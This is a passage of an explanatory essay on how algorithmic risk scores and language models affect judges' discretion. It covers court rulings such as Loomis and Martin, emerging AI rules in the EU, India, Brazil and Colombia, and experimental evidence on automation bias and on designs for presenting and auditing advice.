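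In *State of Iowa v. Martin* (2024), the Iowa Supreme Court upheld the lower court's decision. It held that a judge may consider an unexplained assessment if the defendant knows about it and presents no evidence that it is unsound. This looks circular, since a defendant needs to know how a tool works to show what is wrong with it. The court answered that Martin's lawyer had received the presentence report about two months before the hearing and could have questioned the person who wrote it or asked for more time. That is a fair criticism of the lawyer, but the person who writes such a report may know how to fill in the form without knowing where its weights come from. The court left open what the state must do to show that a tool is validated, because Martin had not raised that point in time.

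Wisconsin requires the presentence report to include a warning to the judge about the risk score, while Iowa leaves it to the defence to find the score's problems. A defendant with a busy lawyer and no expert is better off under Wisconsin's rule. Iowa's rule could expose more about a tool, but only if someone has the time and money to investigate it.

### Surrendering a discretion and fettering it

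An older rule of English public law allows officials to take advice but not to let someone or something else decide for them. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), the housing minister refused a company permission to extract gravel from farmland. His policy was to refuse such requests unless the agriculture minister dropped his objection. The court quashed the refusal because the agriculture minister had, in effect, made the decision.

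An official also may not fetter a discretion, that is, apply a policy so rigidly that no argument could lead to an exception. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970), a government department gave grants for new equipment but refused them for any item that cost less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The House of Lords upheld the refusal because officials may follow a settled policy if they are willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

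If the same principle applies to software, a judge may usually follow a tool's recommendation, but must be ready to hear why a particular case is different. A judge who refused to hear that argument, or who listened but had already resolved never to depart from the tool, would be fettering their discretion. Such a resolve would be much harder to prove than a refusal to listen. If a judge had followed the tool in all 200 of their cases, including 20 with strong arguments for an exception, that would be good evidence of fettering, but a single defendant is unlikely to have those figures.

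Software can also hide the policy from the person making the decision. The officials in *British Oxygen* knew about their £25 limit and could consider whether the cylinders deserved an exception. Kentucky's bail judges heard only a risk level, so they could not sensibly make an exception for a defendant just over a cutoff.

These English cases concern government officials, but appeal courts apply a related idea to judges. In Wisconsin, a judge who imposes a sentence without explaining the reasoning behind it has made an erroneous exercise of discretion. Under both principles, a legislature can still limit discretion by statute, for example by setting a mandatory minimum sentence. The robbery law in Martin's case required the judge to consider an assessment but let the judge decide how much weight to give it.

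### The newer rules and whether they apply yet

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes AI systems as high-risk if they help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. This classification brings extra duties. Administrative tools, such as software that removes names from judgments, are outside this class. There are also exceptions for narrow procedural tasks and for improving work a person has already finished, so software that only polishes a completed judgment might be exempt from the extra duties.

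Makers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them, and a court that uses one must assign its oversight to people with suitable training and authority. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or override its output.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment moved the date for this group of systems to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The postponed parts of the Act include the one on human oversight (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

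India's Supreme Court published draft rules on AI use in courts on 3 June 2026. LiveLaw's *Supreme Court Publishes Draft Regulations On AI Use In Judiciary, Invites Feedback* (2026) reports that the public had until 20 June to comment. The final rules would not take effect everywhere at once. Conventus Law explains that the Chief Justice of India would set the date for the Supreme Court, and each High Court's chief justice would set it for the courts below.

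Brazil's rules are already in place. The National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees the country's courts, issued them in *Resolução Nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025). The CNJ's amendment, *Resolução Nº 674, de 25 de março de 2026* (2026), changed only the membership of the committee that supervises AI in the courts.

Colombia's Constitutional Court set out principles in its 2024 ruling T-323, which concerned a judge who had consulted ChatGPT. Courts elsewhere have relied on guidance. England and Wales reissued its guidance for judges in October 2025, the US federal courts adopted interim guidance in July 2025, and the Supreme Court of Victoria published guidelines, mainly for lawyers and parties, in May 2024.

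### Bans on handing over the decision

All these rules keep the final decision with a judge. In Brazil, courts may not let a language model make decisions on its own, and the judge remains fully responsible for the result. The American interim guidance cautions against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases. Under the English guidance, judges are personally responsible for whatever appears in their name. According to the Victorian guidelines, the court does not use AI to make decisions or prepare reasons.

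India's draft regulations would forbid judicial decisions made solely by algorithm, according to the European Innovation Council and SMEs Executive Agency's *Seeking suggestions of all stakeholders and the general public on draft Regulations* (2026). The argument for such a ban is that someone with the power to depart from the tool must answer for the result. Its weakness is that a judge can comply by agreeing with the tool every time. A judge who spends ten seconds approving an algorithm's draft decision meets the requirement but has hardly exercised any discretion.

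The EU's oversight duty goes further because it covers training and the tool's design as well as the judge's final signature. But a judge who understands automation bias and is able to reject the tool's output may still never do so. Training and good design make independent judgement possible, but they don't show that the judge exercised it.

Brazil also bars its courts from developing or using systems that assess people's traits or behaviour to predict reoffending as a ground for judicial decisions. India's draft would rule out AI for setting sentences, assessing flight risk and predicting reoffending, according to PWOnlyIAS's *AI in the Indian Judiciary* (2026), a summary from an exam-coaching site.

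A ban like Brazil's is much harder to follow in name only, because the judge never receives a prediction to agree with. Wisconsin's approach is weaker because the judge sees the score and must then avoid using it for certain purposes. But under Brazil's ban judges still have to estimate danger themselves, and the New York bail research suggests that their estimates can be worse than a tool's. The ban may also miss simple tools, because Brazil defines an AI system as machine-based. A risk worksheet that an officer fills in by hand, like Virginia's, might fall outside that definition even though it could influence a judge just as much.

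### Telling the parties

A party who doesn't know that a judge used a tool can't point out the tool's errors. The rules differ a good deal on whether judges must disclose their own use of AI.

| Where | Whether a judge must disclose using AI for a decision |
|---|---|
| Colombia | Yes, and the judge must make clear where the results appear |
| Brazil | No, but the court's internal system must automatically record when generative AI helped to write it |
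| England and Wales | Judges generally need not describe their research or preparation |
| US federal courts | The interim guidance encourages users to consider whether to disclose |

Lawyers may face stricter rules than judges. India's draft regulations would require lawyers to disclose their use of AI when they file documents, according to Asia IP's *India's Supreme Court releases draft regulations for use of AI in courts*. Courts have reason to require this, since lawyers have filed documents citing cases that a chatbot had invented. But a judge's use of AI can affect the result more, and the parties cannot check it unless the judge discloses it.

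The objection to compulsory disclosure is that it can become a stock sentence. "The court used AI to help prepare this decision" would be true whether the judge had used it to correct some grammar or had adopted a complete draft unread. The losing party would learn very little, and might wrongly suspect a judge who only corrected grammar. Judges who expect such suspicion may also avoid useful tools.

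Showing the parties what the tool produced would be more useful. Loomis could at least read his scores and the answers behind them before the judge sentenced him. A tenant whose judge worked from an AI summary might have no chance to notice that it left out her week in hospital. Disclosure in the final judgment also comes too late to influence the decision, although it may help with an appeal.

English judges can reasonably reply that they have never had to disclose a clerk's memo or their own rough notes. Requiring them to release every draft could discourage them from testing ideas they later reject. This argument is more persuasive when a judge uses a tool to search or check grammar than when the judge uses it to get a recommendation about who should win. Such a recommendation is closer to advice from an outside expert that the parties never heard.

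### Access to the method

Loomis could dispute the facts used to calculate his score but not how they were weighted, which was secret. Some newer rules give more access to a tool's method.

Brazil's resolution gives judges and court staff access to the premises and method behind an AI system's output and requires that they be able to correct that output. The parties do not get the same access, and companies can keep trade secrets as long as they meet a minimum level of transparency. Bodies representing lawyers, prosecutors and public defenders can see audit and monitoring reports, so a public defenders' office could look for faults that affect many clients, which an individual defendant could rarely afford to do.

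India's draft rules would require internal audits at least once a year, and a committee could suspend a system after a prohibited use, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Can Assist, Not Decide Cases, Says SC Draft Rules* (2026). An audit can catch faults that no party would notice in a single case. But an audit by the court's own staff is less reassuring than one by outsiders, because the staff have more reason to defend a system the court has already bought.

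Access to a tool's method protects judicial discretion only if somebody uses it, and a judge can accept the result without looking at the method. Pennsylvania published its scoring scale, yet most of the judges Pruss interviewed misunderstood the tool. A language model's method is also harder to explain, because no short list of weights shows why its output favored one side. Seeing the judge's question and the documents given to the model would usually help the parties more than a technical description of the model.

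### Reasons and appeals

Judges who must give reasons have to connect the result to the facts, and an appeal court can check whether they did. Abrahamson's proposal in *Loomis* would extend this duty to their use of the tool. Martin's judge came close to meeting it by explaining why the assessment deserved little weight. Under the EU's AI Act, people affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output have a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

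Language models weaken this protection because they can also write the judge's reasons. A judge can accept a model's proposed result and then ask it for three pages of justification. Those pages may address every argument and satisfy an appeal court even though the judge has not weighed any of the arguments.

Appeals are least useful where judges have the most discretion, because appeal courts rarely overturn discretionary decisions. If the law allows a judge to either grant or refuse relief to a late tenant, and the judge refuses because a model suggested it, the refusal will probably stand as long as the written reasons are sound.

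The Colombian ruling shows that a finding of due process can depend heavily on the judge's own account of the decision. The case concerned an autistic child whose family wanted the health insurer to waive fees for treatment. The judge ruled for the child and included ChatGPT's answers to several questions in the judgment. The Constitutional Court told the judiciary's governing council to write guidelines but found no breach of due process, because the judge had reached and justified the decision before consulting the model. That order matters because advice that arrives after a decision cannot have caused it. But a judgment may not present the reasons in the order the judge thought of them.

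Brazil's automatic records could provide better evidence if they included the time of each request and the text the model returned. An auditor could then see whether a judge wrote a decision before asking for help, and how much of the model's draft the judge kept. The resolution requires courts to record that a judge used generative AI to help write a decision, but it does not specify these details. The records are for statistics, monitoring and possible audits, and the resolution does not expressly give the losing party a right to see them.

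## Ways to present and check algorithmic advice

Even when a rule leaves the decision to the judge, someone must choose what the judge sees first and what gets checked afterwards. The Council on Criminal Justice's *AI User Decision Framework* (2026), produced by a task force chaired by Nathan Hecht, a former chief justice of the Texas Supreme Court, advises American agencies on both. It recommends piloting any tool for at least six months if it influences bail or sentencing, comparing the results with existing practice and reassessing the tool every year. It also warns that risk may increase when a tool makes recommendations in areas where judges currently have fuller discretion.

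The framework is not binding. Roberts (2026) introduces the task force's later examples in *Critical Case Studies*. They concern police reports, public defenders and prison classification, but not judges. Most experiments on how to present advice also come from outside the courts, so they suggest what a court could pilot but can't show that it would work.

### Showing a score without a recommendation

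A judge who sees a risk score without a recommendation still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. The judge also loses some of the protection from blame that Albright believes made Kentucky judges more lenient.

Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, ran a field experiment on 19,545 applications to a selective American university. Admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application, with no cutoff or recommended action. The researchers had built two similarly accurate models that gave different scores to more than 70 per cent of applicants, and they randomly chose which model's score the officer saw. Showing the officer the higher score made no meaningful difference to an applicant's chances of admission.

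This is mildly encouraging for sentencing, where judges also read a full file and weigh several aims. But no group of officers received a recommendation, so the experiment cannot show that omitting one kept the score's influence small. Bail judges who know little else about a defendant may rely on a score much more. In Kentucky, bail judges responded to the label "low risk" even where the recommendation stayed the same, so a percentage may be safer than a label.

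The drawback is that each judge then sets a private cutoff, which may increase the differences between judges. A legislature that wants fewer people in jail also gives up an effective way to achieve that.

A court could instead give recommendations only in some cases. In the online experiment in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) asked people to make 25 hypothetical hiring decisions. The most useful recommendations were designed on the assumption that people would follow them only when unsure. People who received them did better than both unaided people and the best algorithm alone. A bail tool might similarly give advice about the safest and riskiest defendants, where New York judges made their clearest errors, and show only a score for the rest. However, McLaughlin and Spiess cite research by Noti and Chen in which people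 relied more on advice when they received it only some of the time, which would make any bad advice more harmful.

### Recording a provisional view first

A judge could read the file and record a provisional decision before seeing the tool's output. The judge's own view would then compete with that output as an anchor for the final decision.

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested whether people judge better if they give their own view before seeing algorithmic advice. In the study, 150 laypeople in Spain assessed defendants' guilt with advice from a fictitious AI system, which was wrong in the last of three cases. Of those who gave their own view first, 66 per cent got that case right, compared with 37 per cent of those who had already seen the advice. Most of this benefit disappeared once the first group saw the advice and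 could confirm or change their answers. At that stage, 43 per cent of them were right, compared with 34 per cent of the other group, and the difference could be due to chance.

Experts also shift their judgments toward AI advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an experiment in which pathology experts made estimates from tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In their final estimates, they gave about equal weight to their first estimate and the advice, whether the advice made those final estimates more or less accurate.

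Resisting advice is a disadvantage when the advice is good. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 70 American doctors. Those who saw a language model's analysis first scored 85 per cent on diagnostic cases, and those who gave their own answers before seeing it scored 82 per cent, which was not a significant difference. Both groups did better than doctors using conventional resources, who scored 75 per cent. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the analysis first did about 9 points better than those who saw it second. The model alone scored close to 90 per cent, so doctors had little to gain from resisting it. Virginia's sentencing tool was a much weaker predictor, so judges would lose less by resisting a tool like that.

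Recording a view can also make people reluctant to change it. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), an experiment on medical imaging, participants revised few of their provisional diagnoses. When they identified something the AI had not flagged, they sought a second opinion in 6 per cent of cases, compared with 11 per cent among people who saw the AI's output from the start. Those figures are imprecise. A judge could similarly defend a first impression.

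The extra step took the doctors in Everett's trial about a minute per case, though that difference could be due to chance. An extra minute matters little in a sentencing hearing, but it matters a lot when a bail hearing lasts only two minutes. The trial also revealed a problem specific to language models. The doctors pasted their answers into the system, and the researchers saw signs that those answers influenced the model's analysis, even though it was instructed to work independently. Judges who want an independent second opinion should therefore leave their provisional view out of the prompt.

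*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) concludes that it is not yet entirely clear how decisions are affected by whether people choose before or after seeing advice, but notes that recording a first choice lets researchers measure how often advice changes people's minds. This may be the best reason for courts to try recording judges' first views. After *Loomis*, an appeal court cannot distinguish a judge who had already chosen prison from one who chose it because of the score, and a time-stamped note of the judge's first view would help. The parties might treat such a note as evidence that the judge had prejudged the case. A court could avoid that by showing the notes only to auditors, but then a defendant could not use them on appeal.

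### Omissions, simple formulas and errors in the record

A tool could list the important facts it leaves out beside each score. For the Harris County magistrates, the list might include how badly the victim was hurt and whether the defendant missed court because he was in custody elsewhere. A specific list should be more useful than Wisconsin's general warnings, because the judge can look for those facts in the file.

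The list requires few resources, but it could encourage bad overrides. The weaker judges in the mid-Atlantic city already gave too much weight to facts outside the tool, such as an out-of-state address. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges which outside facts are most relevant, such as the defendant's finances when setting money bail. The list should therefore include only facts that help predict the outcome or that the law requires the judge to consider. The studies of Kentucky, Virginia and Dane County did not test such lists.

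If the formula is simple, judges and lawyers can also check how the tool calculated its score. Using a simple formula usually reduces accuracy only slightly. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report mixed evidence on whether machine learning predicts crime better than older methods. They suggest that its advantage is greatest with complicated material such as audio or text, whereas risk tools mostly use a few facts such as age and criminal history. But a simple formula is also easier to manipulate. One officer Riley interviewed changed answers to see whether the recommendation would change, which is easier when everyone knows the weights.

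Checking the arithmetic will not catch errors in the recorded facts. Manchanda and colleagues traced some puzzling bail rulings to data-entry errors and missing information about charges in other counties. The Council on Criminal Justice recommends that people be able to challenge decisions influenced by AI, learn how it was used in their case and present new information. That could mean giving the defence the completed worksheet before the hearing. In Kentucky, correcting one answer about means of support could have lowered a defendant's score from 14 points to 13 and brought a recommendation for release.

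Checking an old record takes time, and a defendant who stays in jail meanwhile may lose more from the delay than they gain from the correction. The court could decide bail immediately and reopen the decision if the worksheet proves wrong. Correcting the facts also does not fix an unfair weight or account for a relevant fact the form leaves out.

### Reasons for following the tool

Courts and agencies often require reasons only when someone departs from a tool's advice. The Council on Criminal Justice recommends recording the reason for every override, but does not ask for a reason when the person agrees with the tool. For high-stakes systems, it also recommends detailed logs of decisions.

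Requiring judges to explain only their departures from a tool's advice makes agreeing easier. Suppose a judge has 30 cases in a day, disagrees with the tool in six, and needs ten minutes to explain each departure. Departing in all six would take an extra hour, while agreeing would take no extra time. The judge will probably still depart where the tool seems badly wrong, but may follow it in closer cases. If the court instead required a two-minute explanation in all 30 cases, the total would still be an hour, but departing would take no longer than agreeing.

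Most of the Virginia judges surveyed expected a duty like this to affect decisions. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), a study of AI-assisted decisions outside the courts, also identifies badly aligned incentives as a source of over-reliance on AI. But making overrides more burdensome does not always prevent them. Lee and colleagues describe research by De-Arteaga and colleagues on American child welfare hotlines, where staff were less likely to follow the tool when it displayed a wrong score, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

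A legislature may want to discourage judges from overriding the algorithm. This could improve results on average if most overrides make decisions worse, as they did in the mid-Atlantic city. The policy is reasonable if lawmakers adopt it openly, but a court that describes its tool as purely advisory should not use paperwork to discourage overrides.

The main objection to requiring reasons in every case is that judges will use stock phrases or have a language model write the reasons. It might work better to ask only which fact outside the score mattered most, and whether it supported the tool's advice or counted against it. A judge could answer in one sentence, and "none" would be acceptable. Auditors could then see whether a judge ever named such a fact when following the tool.

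### Summaries, drafts and arguments for both sides

Courts can limit language models to summarising documents and editing text that a judge has already written. Editing poses less risk to judicial discretion than summarising, because the judge has already made the decision. Training can encourage this kind of use. The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* reports that training in the Pakistani trial made judges more likely to decide cases themselves and use AI only to write up their reasoning.

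A summary can influence the outcome of a case before the judge has formed a view. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 online participants AI summaries of product reviews along with some of the reviews. The summaries had more influence on people who read them first, while the reviews had about the same influence in either order. Participants said the reviews were more helpful and often underestimated how much the summaries had affected them. Choosing a product is very different from deciding a lawsuit, but the result suggests that judges should read the parties' own arguments first and then use a summary to check whether they missed anything. Working in that order would lose much of the time a summary saves.

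Draft outcomes could save more time and carry a larger risk, because they give the judge a finished answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment with 853 people who could decline to answer a question. The share of responses that were "I don't know" or similar was 35 per cent without AI advice and 1 per cent with it. When correct answers earned money, the shares were 39 and 7 per cent. Judges usually cannot decline to decide, but they can ask for more evidence or further argument. A court that introduces drafts could check whether judges do so less often.

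A judge could instead ask the model for the strongest case for each side, without asking who should win. A Lawfare article describes a model that was given a question containing a made-up account of an earlier decision and reasoned from it as if it were true. A judge who asks why a late tenant should lose may likewise get a persuasive answer to a one-sided question. Asking for both sides would help by making the question more balanced, although a false statement of the law in the question could still distort both answers.

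The two arguments may also look equally strong even when one side has a hopeless case. If the model suggests a point that neither party raised, fairness requires the judge to let the parties respond before relying on it. That takes longer than accepting a draft, so this approach suits hard cases better than routine ones.

### Why an override rate is not enough

The Council on Criminal Justice recommends publishing how often people override a tool and why. The override rate alone doesn't show whether the overrides were sound. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment with AI advice on German listings, separates four outcomes: following good advice, overriding bad advice, following bad advice and overriding good advice. In the invented example below, two judges each decide 100 cases in which the tool's advice is right 80 times.

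| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Follows right advice | 75 | 64 |
| Overrides wrong advice | 15 | 4 |
| Follows wrong advice | 5 | 16 |
| Overrides right advice | 5 | 16 |
| Override rate | 20% | 20% |
| Right decisions | 90 | 68 |

Judge A makes 10 more correct decisions than the tool would have. Judge B does no better than someone who chose 20 cases at random to override, because the tool would have been right in 16 of them on average. Both judges would have the same published rate.

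Real override rates are not much more informative, since the better and weaker bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city overrode the tool about equally often. But a high rate may be a warning sign in other settings. Angelova and colleagues cite a study of hiring by Hoffman, Kahn and Li in which managers who overrode more often made worse hires.

Extreme rates of agreement or disagreement still deserve a closer look. Agudo and colleagues cite figures from Catalonia, where officials disagreed with a prison risk tool only 3.2 per cent of the time, although just 18 per cent of the prisoners it rated high-risk reoffended. Those figures are a good reason to read some of the files, though they do not prove that the officials were wrong to agree, since an 18 per cent risk may be high for that group.

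### Feedback, reviews and signs of narrowing

Courts could tell judges what happened to the people they released. Bail judges rarely have another systematic way of learning from their mistakes, but this feedback can only show which released people were arrested again, not which jailed people would have behaved, so it may make judges harsher. Single cases can also mislead. The weaker mid-Atlantic judges jailed more people after seeing one released defendant charged with a serious violent crime. A yearly comparison with colleagues who released a similar share of defendants would be better. At sentencing, reoffending figures would cover only one of the judge's aims.

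Courts should also review a sample of cases in which the judge agreed with the tool, because an override rate would not distinguish automation bias from ordinary agreement. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists. When a supposed AI system suggested the wrong category for a mammogram, the accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

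A second judge could reread the sampled files without seeing the tool's advice or the first judge's decision. This takes judges' time, and a different answer would not prove an error, since judges often disagree without any tool. The court therefore needs to compare rates of disagreement with and without the tool. If second judges disagreed with 20 per cent of decisions made without the tool and 30 per cent of similar decisions that followed its advice, the advice would probably be changing results.

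If a tool narrows what judges consider, the effect would be clearest in exceptional cases. Before introducing it, a court could record how often judges excuse late filings because of illness, or how far sentences for the same offence vary with provocation. The court could later check whether those facts still matter. Exceptions are rare, so a fall from 10 a year to 6 in one courthouse could easily be chance, and several courts would need to combine their records. Courts may not learn of the problem from public complaints, because in experiments by Chen and colleagues, even minimal human review generally made an algorithm's decisions seem as fair as a human's.

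Monitoring can change what judges do. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers accepted about 14 per cent fewer AI recommendations when their evaluator could see how much they relied on the AI. Judges might similarly override good advice in order to look independent, particularly if a court publishes their individual rates. Publishing figures for whole courts would reduce that pressure but would also hide judges like Judge B.

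### Less freedom for judges whose overrides do badly

The most controversial proposal is to restrict overrides only for judges who use them badly. The argument for it is strong on accuracy alone. In the example above, the two judges get an average of 79 cases right. Banning all overrides would raise that to 80, but would lose Judge A's good overrides. Banning only Judge B's overrides would raise it to 85.

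The proposal depends on some judges being consistently worse at overriding the tool, rather than unlucky. In the mid-Atlantic city, the differences between judges seemed to persist. If a judge's early results predicted a misconduct rate 1 percentage point above the tool's, the later rate was on average 0.69 points above it, though the margin of error is wide. Angelova and colleagues suggest that weaker judges learn from better ones, rather than proposing a ban, and leave open how to constrain them if that fails. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) is more pessimistic about oversight in general. It argues that people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong and that their discretion can add new inconsistency and bias.

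One objection is that the court could restrict the wrong judges. The bail estimates are much better at showing that judges differ than at ranking any one judge, and a judge with few cases could look bad by chance. The ranking also depends on what counts as a bad result, and sentencing has no agreed measure, so a judge who is lenient with young offenders for a lawful reason could lose that freedom because some of them reoffend.

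The threat to judicial independence is a deeper problem. Whoever chose the measure and the pass mark would gain power over judges, and a government could use that power against judges who release unpopular defendants. Even without interference, judges might decide cases to protect their ratings. Appeal courts also correct judges, but they do so one case at a time and give reasons specific to that case.

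Equal authority matters to the parties too. Suppose two defendants have the same score and the same good reason for an exception, but only one appears before a judge who is allowed to grant it. The other defendant's argument cannot succeed, however strong it is. Supporters of unequal authority can reply that defendants already get better or worse decisions depending on the judge, and that a bad judge's freedom does little for someone wrongly jailed. But a legislature that limits discretion normally limits it for every judge, and a judge who can never depart from a tool is no longer exercising discretion.

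A second opinion on overrides of the tool would be easier to defend than a ban on them. A court could ask another judge to promptly review a sample of every judge's overrides, and a larger sample if a judge's record over several hundred bail cases was poor. The first judge would keep the final say but would have to consider the colleague's reasons. The colleague should also review some cases in which the first judge followed the tool, to avoid creating a new bias towards it.
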